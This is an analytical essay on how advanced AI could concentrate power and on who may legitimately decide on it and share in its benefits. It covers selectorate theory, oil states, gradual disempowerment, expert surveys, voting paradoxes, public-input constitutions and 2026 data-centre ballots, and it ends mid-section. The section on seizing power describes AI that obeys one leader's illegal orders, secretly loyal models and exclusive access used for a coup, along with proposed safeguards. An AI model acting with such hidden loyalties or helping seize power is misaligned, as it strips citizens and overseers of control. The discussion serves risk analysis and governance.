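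In their example, a leader has $1,000. She can spend it on a public good worth $20 to every citizen or divide it among her supporters. If she needs ten supporters, they would rather have $100 each. If she needs 100, dividing the money would give them only $10 each, so they prefer the public good. The two options are equally good for them when she needs 50.

Real governments provide both kinds of goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, assume that the value of each good grows with the square root of its amount, so each extra dollar's worth adds less value than the one before. A leader who wants to please her supporters should then divide the budget so that the last dollar spent on either good pleases them equally. In the $1,000 example, giving every citizen $1 worth of the public good costs $50, so a leader who needs W supporters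 should spend a share of W/(W + 50) of the budget on public goods.

| Supporters needed | Spending on public goods | Public goods for each citizen | Private reward for each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $952 | $19.05 | $0.05 |
| 100 | $667 | $13.33 | $3.33 |
| 50 | $500 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $167 | $3.33 | $83.33 |
| 1 | $20 | $0.39 | $980.39 |

If AI let a leader need only ten supporters instead of 100, ordinary citizens would get a quarter as much from her. But AI might also make the country much richer. If her budget grew tenfold, each citizen would get $33.33, two and a half times the original amount. People can therefore lose leverage without becoming poorer, but they would have less power to object if the leader changed her mind.

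The table overstates what the public gets because it assumes that the leader spends the whole budget. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that leaders can keep more of it for themselves when their supporters are easy to replace. A supporter who helps a challenger win power may then be replaced by someone the challenger prefers. If the challenger needs ten supporters and can choose from 1,000 people, her chance of staying in the group is only 1%, so she will stay loyal to the present leader for a smaller reward. By the same logic, an official who knows that AI could do her job has more reason to be loyal even before the leader has replaced anyone.

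Leaders also provide some public goods because healthy, informed citizens produce more and pay more tax. They would have less reason to do so if AI did most of the producing.

Some evidence supports the theory. *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, found that districts with smaller winning coalitions got more private goods, such as maize vouchers, while those with larger ones got better access to health care and electricity. It also counted road construction as a private good, which is debatable. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they stay in power, but that the size of the winning coalition matters more. The theory's creators helped run both tests. Critics have faulted the statistics in some earlier tests, and the creators accepted part of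 the criticism but still hold that coalition size predicts what governments provide.

The theory is also somewhat reassuring for democracies. Election rules determine how many supporters a democratic leader needs, so she needs just as many votes after AI has replaced the workers. To stay in power with fewer, she would have to rig the election or ignore the result, which until now has required help from officials and soldiers.

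Some of the people she relies on would resist being replaced. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that members of a winning coalition usually oppose shrinking it, because any of them might be removed. A leader who wants to shrink it anyway has to act suddenly. In July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called a meeting of leading officials and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters. Guards led them away, and those who remained cheered. A leader with capable AI could replace officials just as suddenly, or one department at a time.

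### The comparison with oil states

Oil-rich states offer a partial test of the leverage argument, because a government can sell oil without much work from its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) compares a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour with one funded by oil.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied data on 108 countries from 1972 to 1994. Their index of the freedoms that help people organise combined civil liberties, the number of radios, general strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue. In countries where leaders needed the fewest supporters and unrest was growing, extra oil revenue or foreign aid worth 10% of GDP lowered the index by about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. They argue that restricting these freedoms makes a revolt harder but also damages the economy, and a leader with oil revenue can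 withstand the damage.

The same study contains evidence against a broader comparison. Where leaders needed many supporters, oil and aid had no significant effect on these freedoms. The effects were also weaker when unrest was falling. Even in countries with small winning coalitions and growing unrest, oil worth 10% of GDP shrank those coalitions by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call their measure of unrest primitive, and other differences between countries could explain part of the pattern.

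These results suggest that oil income makes unaccountable governments worse, but they give little reason to think that it turns democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still is. However, oil replaces only taxpayers, while AI might also replace the police, soldiers and officials that an oil state still needs. The comparison with oil could therefore understate the danger of AI, though one study of one period isn't enough to show by how much.

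### Would people still be needed?

Machines have replaced workers for centuries, and people have found other jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may be able to do the new jobs as well. Carvalho writes that when machines took over manual tasks in the Industrial Revolution, people moved into work that required more thought, which is the kind of work AI can now do. He notes that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson wrote in 2023 that AI did not seem to be advancing enough to cause mass unemployment, but it has advanced a great deal since then.

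A better objection is that people can keep selling their work even if AI is better at everything, because computing power and robots are limited and their owners will use them where they earn most. This is true, but wages might be very low. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. If robots that cheap were plentiful and could do a job just as well, no employer would pay a person much more than $1 an hour to do it.

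People may always prefer human nurses, priests and footballers, and these jobs could pay well. But they would give workers leverage only if stopping work hurt the people in charge. A footballers' strike would annoy a ruler, but she might lose power if the only engineers who could repair her data centres went on strike. Even if demand for human work lasts, a few specialists could therefore hold the leverage instead of the general public.

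It would also do little to prevent a coup, since someone seizing power doesn't need to replace the whole workforce. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

### Seizing power with AI

Military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rare in mature democracies because most soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Anyone planning a coup has to recruit people who might refuse or report the plan. Forethought argues that AI could remove the need for such recruits once it surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking.

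An AI workforce might openly obey one leader, who could then give illegal orders without anyone's consent. AI systems might also be secretly loyal to someone, most likely an executive of the company that built them, while appearing to serve the government or army that uses them. Finally, a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves, which would give them far better planning, persuasion and weapons research than anyone trying to stop them would have. Each of these makes the others more likely. For example, an executive whose AI workforce had replaced the engineers could order it to build secret loyalties into later models.

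| Risk factor | Forethought's main safeguards |
|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | Train AI to follow the law, and divide command of military AI among several officials |
| Secret loyalties | Let independent auditors examine models and training data, protect the training process from insiders, including executives, and use several developers for military systems |
| Exclusive access | Disclose what the best models can do, share many of their abilities with legislators, auditors and staff, and avoid a single national AI project unless other risks require it |

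Open obedience seems the most likely of the three, because it doesn't require a conspiracy. A president can reasonably say that the army's machines should obey the commander-in-chief. Forethought wants them to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should, but accepts that this is hard to specify when officials disagree about what the law allows. Governments may not welcome such refusals. One court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic partly because the Pentagon feared them. An AI that can refuse to help with a coup can also refuse a legitimate order by mistake, and whoever trains it has a lot of influence over which orders it refuses.

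A leader could also remove the safeguards on the way to taking power. Forethought replies that some safeguards, such as terms in a supplier's contract, can't be changed without another party's agreement. Many would-be dictators may be opportunists who would act only if they got an easy chance. And nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to agree on protections now. These are good reasons to adopt the safeguards early, while few people have much to gain from blocking them.

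Competition among AI developers should also help. If several companies have equally good models, none of them can easily overpower the rest, and an auditor can use one company's AI to examine another's. Carvalho thinks that cheap, widely available AI would shrink the leading companies' market power and reduce the danger, but not remove it. American developers are now only a few months apart, but Forethought expects their number to fall because training costs are rising, because a company that automates its own research could pull far ahead, and because governments may centralise development to pool computing power or to keep powerful AI from terrorists and rival states.

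But competition among developers does not restore anyone else's leverage. Ten companies selling robot soldiers would make human soldiers just as unnecessary as one company would. A government can also change suppliers if one refuses its terms, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI.

### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if nobody tries to take it from them. They argue that economies, cultures and governments now serve people fairly well because people influence them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, by doing the work and thinking these systems depend on. A newspaper, for instance, needs journalists, who can object to what it prints.

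If AI takes over the work, people lose the second kind of influence, and the first may weaken too. AI may also be better than people at pursuing profitable but harmful goals, such as keeping users hooked on an app. Damage in one area spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to get laws passed that make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment. They think it could leave people unable to control resources or affect what happens to them, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

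This can happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a ministry that uses AI may serve the public faster. Each decision can make sense for the people who make it, but everyone shares the loss of leverage. That makes the loss an externality, and regulating one company at a time would do little about it.

Property rights could protect people who no longer earn wages. They might live on dividends, as some pensioners do, and a public wealth fund could spread ownership more widely. Very rich people also want courts to enforce property rights, and small shareholders may benefit from the same laws. But many people own very little, and the value of a claim on a company's profits depends on the state's willingness to enforce it. The samurai had a legal claim to hereditary stipends, which the Meiji government replaced with bonds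 in 1876, largely on its own terms.

Courts can restrain even a hostile government, as Judge Lin did when she blocked one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. But they have no armies and depend on officials to obey them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) adds that legal doctrines such as due process assume that people make the decisions. A judge can ask an official why she refused someone benefits, but may learn much less from an AI system that refused a million applications. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about courts coming to rely on AI themselves.

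Voting is probably the best protection, because it gives people influence whether or not they work, and the oil evidence suggests that established democracies can withstand a government with independent income. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. That could happen if AI shaped most of what voters read, or if a government depended so heavily on a few AI companies for revenue and administration that no party could defy them. Elections also work only if losers leave office. Today a president who refused to leave would need many people to help her stay. If she could use obedient machines in place of those people, the slow loss of influence would have made a deliberate seizure of power much easier.

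Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one describe society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who fear losing power usually organise against it. They may do so long before AI can replace them, since they act on what they expect, just as customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks the resulting conflict could slow, reverse or redirect the adoption of AI.

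This is a strong objection to calling the process inevitable, and people have already resisted in small ways. For example, complaints from OpenAI employees led Greg Brockman to abandon a political donation. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss how one part of society can check another, so Jedlička somewhat overstates how passive their account is. Resistance also has to come while people still have leverage. Those employees had it because OpenAI needed them, and they could lose it if AI took over the company's research. Serious unrest might even help a leader who wanted an excuse for emergency powers.

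### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts how serious they considered power concentration and other risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For most questions, participants rated only the risks they knew about.

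Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits, which the study treated as a single risk, ranked fourth of 24 for expected severity over five years. It scored 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks that each scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little. The experts gave it an average 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the average fell to 11%. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

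The 18% covers more than the chance of an AI-enabled coup. The risk included growing inequality as well as the concentration of power, and a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a less measurable harm such as the global collapse of democracy. A 15% fall in OpenAI's valuation would cost its investors over $100 billion. Some experts may have imagined a dictatorship and others a large financial loss.

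Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts specialise in AI risks and have no record of accurate forecasting. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. The researchers could track invitations to 826 people, only 20% of whom completed the survey. About 79% of the participants came from Europe or North America. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts disagreed especially about risks with no historical record to guide them, including this one.

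The study is good evidence that many people who work on AI risks consider power concentration one of the most serious and expect ordinary precautions to leave much of the danger in place, but it is weak evidence for any particular probability. It also doesn't test the leverage argument independently, because some participants may have rated the risk highly after reading that argument. Expert agreement can't establish what happens when a government no longer needs most of its citizens, because no government has been in that position. Researchers would learn more by tracking how many soldiers and officials a leader would still have to persuade before she could ignore an election.

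## Who has a right to decide

Legitimacy is the right to decide, not just the ability to do so, and a ruler who no longer needs anyone's help may still lack it. People who claim legitimacy for decisions about AI usually appeal to one of five grounds: owning the model, understanding it, having people's consent, being affected by the decision, or holding a democratic mandate.

An invented case helps to test them. A developer has finished a model that would make 70% of the world's people noticeably better off, mostly through cheaper medicine and better schooling, but would do little for the other 30%. In its first year, the model would also have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. Each person's risk of dying in that catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000, slightly less than an American's yearly risk of dying on the roads. Across 8.2 billion people, that comes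 to 820,000 expected deaths.

### Ownership and expertise

A developer that built and paid for a model owns it, but ownership alone doesn't establish a right to release it. The argument that it does assumes that owners may do what they like with their property. That is false as stated, because owning a car doesn't entitle anyone to drive it along the pavement. Even the philosopher Robert Nozick, a strong defender of property rights, wrote that owning a knife let him leave it where he liked, but not in somebody's chest.

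Putting people at risk is harder to judge than stabbing them, since nearly everything people do puts others in a little danger. But ownership can't determine how much danger is too much. It gives a developer that thinks a 1 in 1,000 risk is too high much better grounds for withholding a model than it gives another developer for releasing one.

One argument for letting experts decide is that a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people, and experts are less likely to make one. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites the philosopher David Estlund's name for the error in this argument, the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon knows far more about an operation than her patient does, but the patient decides whether to have it. Similarly, engineers can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they have no special knowledge of whether cheaper medicine is worth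 that risk.

Rost also describes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's more promising route from expertise to authority. Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A patient who knows no pharmacology can still sensibly rely on a drug regulator, because she can look at its record.

A developer's track record is weak evidence of its risk of causing a rare disaster. A developer would have a 99% chance of releasing ten models without a disaster if each release carried a 1 in 1,000 risk, and a 90% chance if each carried a 1 in 100 risk. Ten safe releases therefore barely help anyone tell a careful developer from one ten times as dangerous.

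Democracies hand some decisions to experts, such as central bankers, but elected officials can monitor how the experts perform and take the power back. Rost argues that this would fail if the expert were a superintelligence, because nobody could tell whether it was governing well. A milder version of the problem already exists when only a developer's staff understand its newest model. Bostrom and colleagues think that decision-makers need some technical understanding themselves, because otherwise they have to treat AI as a black box about which experts say cryptic and conflicting things. Experts have a strong claim to give advice before anyone decides on a release, but not to make the decision.

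### Consent

It is usually wrong to expose people to a deadly risk without their agreement. Releasing the model would expose everyone, so by this argument the developer needs everyone's agreement, which it doesn't have. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk. They conclude that she is owed a share of the benefits, which is a separate matter from who should decide. Rost cites researchers who think nobody may build superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent.

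Taken literally, the argument gives each of 8.2 billion people a veto. It would also forbid driving, which puts strangers at risk every day. If the model's medicines would save two million lives in the first year, more than twice the expected deaths from releasing it, one person's refusal would let many patients die who never agreed to wait. Defenders of consent can reply that imposing a danger is worse than failing to provide a cure. Most people accept some version of that, but few would still accept it if enough patients died as a result.

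AI might also make consent worth less. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system so skilled at argument that it could get almost anyone to accept almost any deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser of her own.

### Everyone affected, including foreigners and the unborn

A less demanding principle is that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, though not a veto. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and somebody has to choose the group first. He concluded that the group should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. That is far too broad for most decisions, but it seems right for decisions about a model that could kill a tenth of humanity.

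It is less clear that everybody should have an equal say. A woman with a cancer that the model might cure has much more to gain than a healthy man of the same age. Some philosophers would give people influence in proportion to their stakes. In this case the danger is the same for everyone while the benefits vary, so weighting votes by stakes would favour the people who want the model released. Somebody would also have to measure the stakes, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their own.

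Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If their government approved the release, the other 96% would run the same risk without having had a say. A worldwide vote would have problems too. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with over 1.4 billion. If countries voted by population instead, India and China would together have about 35% of the votes, and China's government would cast its share without having won a free election.

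People who aren't born yet can't vote under any system. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and advise them but can't overrule them. A guardian who could vote on behalf of future people would have to guess what they want. She would probably vote to delay the model if that made it safer. She might reason that a five-year delay would seriously harm present patients but barely affect people born in 2060, who would have the medicines either way, while a catastrophe would damage the world they grow up in.

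The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that decisions this big change who meets whom and which children they have. Most people alive in a hundred years would owe their existence to the decision, so they could hardly complain that it had made them worse off. This weakens the idea that future people have a right against the developer, but not the simpler idea that a world with fewer disasters is better for whoever lives in it.

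### A democratic mandate

Even people with the same facts will disagree about the release. If everyone's opinion counts equally, voting is the obvious way to settle the disagreement, so an elected government, or the voters themselves, should decide.

Rost summarises several defences of this view. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. A developer's board that met in private would fail this test even if it weighed everyone's interests perfectly. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that large and varied groups can reach better decisions than a few abler individuals. Under Philip Pettit's definition of freedom, a person is unfree if anyone has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their life, even if that power is used kindly. His argument supports courts and rights of appeal as well as elections,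 because an elected government that nobody could challenge would also have that power.

If the effects stayed inside one country, a mandate would easily beat the other four grounds. In this case it has two gaps. A vote of Americans covers only Americans, and the 70% who would benefit could outvote the 30% who would get the danger and little else. Still, an elected legislature has a better claim than a company's board, because at least some of the people at risk can vote it out. (Whether a president or defence secretary can claim the same mandate was one of the issues in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.)

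### A vote that goes round in circles

Even if someone found a fair way to ask everybody, the answer could still be useless. For example, there might be three possible policies: release the model to everyone, restrict it to vetted hospitals, companies and governments, or pause until it is safer. The public might fall into three groups.

| Group | Share | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
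|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who want the benefits soon | 35% | Release | Restrict | Pause |
| People who mainly fear misuse | 34% | Restrict | Pause | Release |
| People who mainly fear concentrated power | 31% | Pause | Release | Restrict |

The third group would rather nobody had the model, but if anyone is going to have it, they want everyone to.

In a vote between release and restrict, release wins by 66% to 34%. Restrict beats pause by 69% to 31%, but pause beats release by 65% to 35%. Whichever option the government chooses, about two-thirds of the public would prefer one particular alternative. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

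Whoever sets the order of voting, which could be a developer, can then choose the result without changing anyone's mind. If the first vote is between release and restrict, release wins and then loses to pause. If the first vote is between restrict and pause, restrict wins and then loses to release. If the first vote is between pause and release, pause wins and then loses to restrict.

Cycles seem to be uncommon in real elections. If voters ranked three options at random, a large electorate would produce a cycle about 9% of the time, and real opinions are usually more orderly. The economist Duncan Black showed that cycles can't occur if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Release, restrict and pause seem to lie along such a line, from loosest to strictest, but the third group breaks the pattern by ranking restrict, the middle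 option, last. If they ranked it second, it would beat both of the others. So this cycle depends on many people worrying more about who controls AI than about how much AI there is.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. The collective ranking has to compare every pair of options and be consistent, so that if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, X ranks above Z. He also required the rules to meet four other conditions.

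1. The rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
3. The collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of Z.
4. Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule for two or more people can meet all these requirements. Majority voting meets the four conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a consistent ranking. Other rules break at least one of the conditions. The Borda count, for instance, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. With the groups above, counting each 1% of the public as one voter, restrict gets 103 points, release 101 and pause 96.

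Now suppose that 3% of the public, all from the group that fears misuse, decide that pausing is even worse than releasing the model. They still prefer restrict to release, but release now gets 104 points and overtakes restrict, which breaks the third condition. An advertising campaign against pausing could therefore get the model released without persuading anyone that release is better than restriction.

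Arrow's theorem proves that, with three or more options, no rule based only on rankings works for every possible set of opinions. A rule can still work well for the opinions people actually have, and majority voting is fine for a choice between two options. The theorem therefore doesn't show that democracy is incoherent or that "what the public wants" is meaningless, as people sometimes think. It also doesn't cover rules that use scores. If people could score each policy out of ten, a rule could take account of how strongly they felt, though they might exaggerate and there is no agreed way to compare one person's seven with another's.

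The theorem doesn't support leaving the decision to a company either. Anthropic's seven founders also vote, and a group of seven can produce a cycle just as a group of seven billion can. A single chief executive would avoid cycles, but only by being the dictator that the fourth condition excludes.

### Bargains, rights and separate systems

One reply is that people with opposed preferences should do more than vote, because they can bargain and look for a policy that wasn't on the list. Suppose each group values its favourite policy at 10, its second choice at 5 and its third at 0. Suppose also that each group values a staged release at 6, where vetted users get the model first and everyone else gets it after a year of tests. If the original three policies are equally likely, each group can expect 5 without a deal, so everyone should accept the compromise.

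The outcome of bargaining depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. A group whose preferred option is already the default gets what it wants by refusing to agree. No US law requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model, so the people who want releases have the least reason to compromise. Changing the default, for instance by requiring a licence, would shift bargaining power before talks began.

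Another reply is that some things shouldn't be up for a vote. If people have a right not to be killed for other people's benefit, it protects the 30% from the 70%. An absolute right against any risk would forbid driving, so the right needs a threshold, such as those set by safety regulators. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has held that an industry should not normally expose members of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. The risk in the invented model is exactly at that limit. But the regulator was stricter about accidents that could kill 50 or more people at once, and limited the chance of such an accident to 1 in 5,000 a year. The chance of catastrophe in the model is five times that, and the catastrophe would kill 820 million people.

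By that standard nobody may release the model, however many people vote for it. This seems to be the best answer to the case, but rights can rule out a policy without determining which of the others to adopt. People also disagree about which rights exist and where the thresholds lie. A legislature or a court has to settle these matters, which again raises the question of who has authority.

A third reply is to allow more than one answer. A devout Catholic and a militant atheist can use chatbots with different views on religion, and neither needs to outvote the other. This works very well for behaviour that affects only the user, which is a large share of what people ask AI to do. It fails when one person's system can hurt somebody else. For example, a country that refused the invented model would face the same catastrophe as one that welcomed it.

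### Asking the public how a model should behave

Developers have tried to give the public some influence over their models. Anthropic trains Claude partly with Constitutional AI, which teaches the model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to let members of the public write one. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the design. About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, used an online platform called Polis to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

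Polis sorted the participants into two groups that held different opinions but agreed on most statements. The organisers built the constitution from statements with broad support in both groups. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that about half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with those in the company's in-house one. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do instead of what it should avoid.

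In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) then trained a model on the public's constitution and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including age and disability, and did equally well at language and mathematics.

So ordinary people can write rules that produce a usable model. But keeping the statements that both groups liked and dropping the ones that divided them mostly avoids conflict rather than resolving it. That works for a list of principles, which can leave out divisive points, but not for a decision about release, which has to be made even if the groups disagree.

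The experiment didn't bind Anthropic, which decided how much influence the public had. The model was for research, and the company kept using its own constitution for the models it sold. In March 2024 it did add one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, when it trained Claude 3.

Other developers have kept the same control. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic methods for deciding how AI should behave. Meta had 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discuss chatbots in a forum run with Stanford University. In 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world to judge answers from its models and compared their judgments with its written rules. It then changed some of the rules, but it chose which suggestions to accept.

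Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, place most participatory AI projects on the "informing" and "consulting" rungs of a well-known ladder of public participation, whose top rung is citizen control. They also distinguish a duty an institution owes within its own chain of command from a right a person can invoke. North Carolina, for example, directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but by its own terms the directive creates no enforceable right, so someone who gets no notice cannot use it to demand one. Participants in the developers' experiments also had no right they could enforce.

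There are decent reasons not to bind a company to the results of such an exercise. A thousand volunteers on a website aren't an electorate, they may overlook a dangerous gap in the rules, and nobody can vote them out. A developer could still promise in advance to adopt what the public recommends unless it publishes a reason for refusing. That would be a small burden and would show how often the public and the company disagree. None of these experiments asked people whether a model should be released at all.

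### What voters have decided directly

Americans have had binding votes on the data centres that run AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in 40, according to a tally by Ballotpedia and CNBC in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports that 12 of those were city charter amendments banning the largest facilities. Other measures capped electricity demand, often at 25 megawatts, or paused construction for 180 days.

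Most results weren't close. In a wider count of 47 measures, 10 of them advisory, Lundry (2026) found in *Data Center Doldrums* that the side favouring restrictions won 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the council's rezoning of some 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where 325 people voted against stricter reviews of large industrial projects and 105 voted for them. The measure wouldn't have affected the data centre already planned there, and the mayor rejected the idea that it was a simple referendum on data centres (Greenwood, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, 2026). The industry won more clearly on 1 December in Clarksville, Arkansas, where about 65% of some 1,006 voters approved bonds for a $6.6 billion project already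 under construction (Arkansas Advocate, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, 2026). Supporters promised more than 200 permanent jobs, and the developer had given $150,000 to the local schools. An opponent thought such spending helped win people over.

The exit polls give some support to reading these votes as a judgment on AI. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help were more open to one.

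Lundry disagrees, and thinks voters were worried about their bills. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, in Talking Points Memo, describes an August survey of 1,000 adults that fits neither reading very well. When people explained in their own words why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its industry, and only 10% utility costs. Many people who voted for a ban probably had several reasons, which a ballot paper doesn't record.

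A national poll in October suggests that people separate what AI does for them from what it does to everyone. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally, so at least 7% thought both. People would feel this way about a technology with large externalities, so high sales don't prove public approval. In the same poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

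None of this would settle what a government should do about the invented model. A third of Americans see a high risk of extinction, but the pollsters didn't ask them what "high" meant or how much risk they would accept for a cure for cancer. Local voters decided where companies may build, but not what they may train or release. Even that power is limited. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that state law often protects already approved projects, and a company that loses in one town can try another.

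How local officials and campaigners word a measure may also affect the result. Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 76% when the ballot named data centres and 64% when it didn't, though the towns may have differed in other ways. Majority preferences can't form a cycle when there are only two options, but someone still chooses those options before the vote.

The same voters also elected a Congress that could require developers to get permission before releasing a dangerous model, though people in other countries would have no vote on that either.

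## Who has a claim on the benefits, and how they could be shared

People who have no vote on AI may still have a claim to some of the money it makes. They might have paid to build it, supplied the data or research behind it, or faced the danger of an accident, or they might be poor enough to need the money. Unlike an investor, who contributed money, a farmer in Malawi who has never been online can base her claim only on her poverty and on a risk she never agreed to take.

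### Ownership and investment

Investors would not pay for frontier models if they expected nothing back. This gives them a claim to enough of the profit to make the investment worthwhile, which may be much less than all of it. That amount is hard to determine. Someone who backs twenty companies equally and loses everything on nineteen needs a twentyfold return on the last one to break even, so a government that looks only at the successful company may take too much.

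Owners also rarely keep most of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations, while most of the rest went to consumers as lower prices. If AI follows this pattern, the public will get most of the benefits without any special scheme. But a few dominant companies might keep much more than 2%, and lower prices do little to help people who have lost their income.

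In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) compare how two inventions were shared. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Women and babies elsewhere died in births that forceps could have made safer. Volvo invented the modern seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use it without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve a return for their effort, but argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from a technology as important as advanced AI.

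### Data and public research

Language models learn from text that many millions of people wrote, and governments paid for much of the research behind these models. Robert Nozick thought people who passively benefit from a public good don't usually owe anything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies are not passive, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

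The reply shows that companies owe something, but not how much. A tenth of Anthropic's revenue would be about $6.8 billion a year at its latest pace. If the company split that among a billion people whose writing it had used, each would get about $6.80 a year. Authors can have much stronger claims over particular works. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies.

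Nobody can measure what each person contributed to the world's knowledge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this is a reason to pay everyone. Paying everyone is practical, but some of those people contributed almost nothing, so their claim has to be based on something other than contribution.

### Exposure to risk

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which people endangered by someone else's activity should receive payment for the expected harm. The principle matters most when compensation afterwards would be impossible because the victims would be dead or the company responsible would be bankrupt.

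The payments could be enormous. In the hypothetical case in the last section, a new model gave each person a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. US regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, so compensation for that risk would be about $1,300 per person. Paying all 8.2 billion people would cost about $10.7 trillion, or seven times Anthropic's value when it listed its shares.

Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging companies for the harm they do, without crediting them for the good, could discourage useful inventions. In the invented case, 70% of people would get better medicine and schooling, which might be enough compensation. Paying only the other 30% would cost $3.2 trillion. Regulators in poorer countries use much lower values for a life, because people with less money spend less on safety. Using local values would make the scheme cheaper, but an Azerbaijani villager would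 then get far less than an American for the same risk, which seems unfair.

### Need, and why a little is much better than nothing

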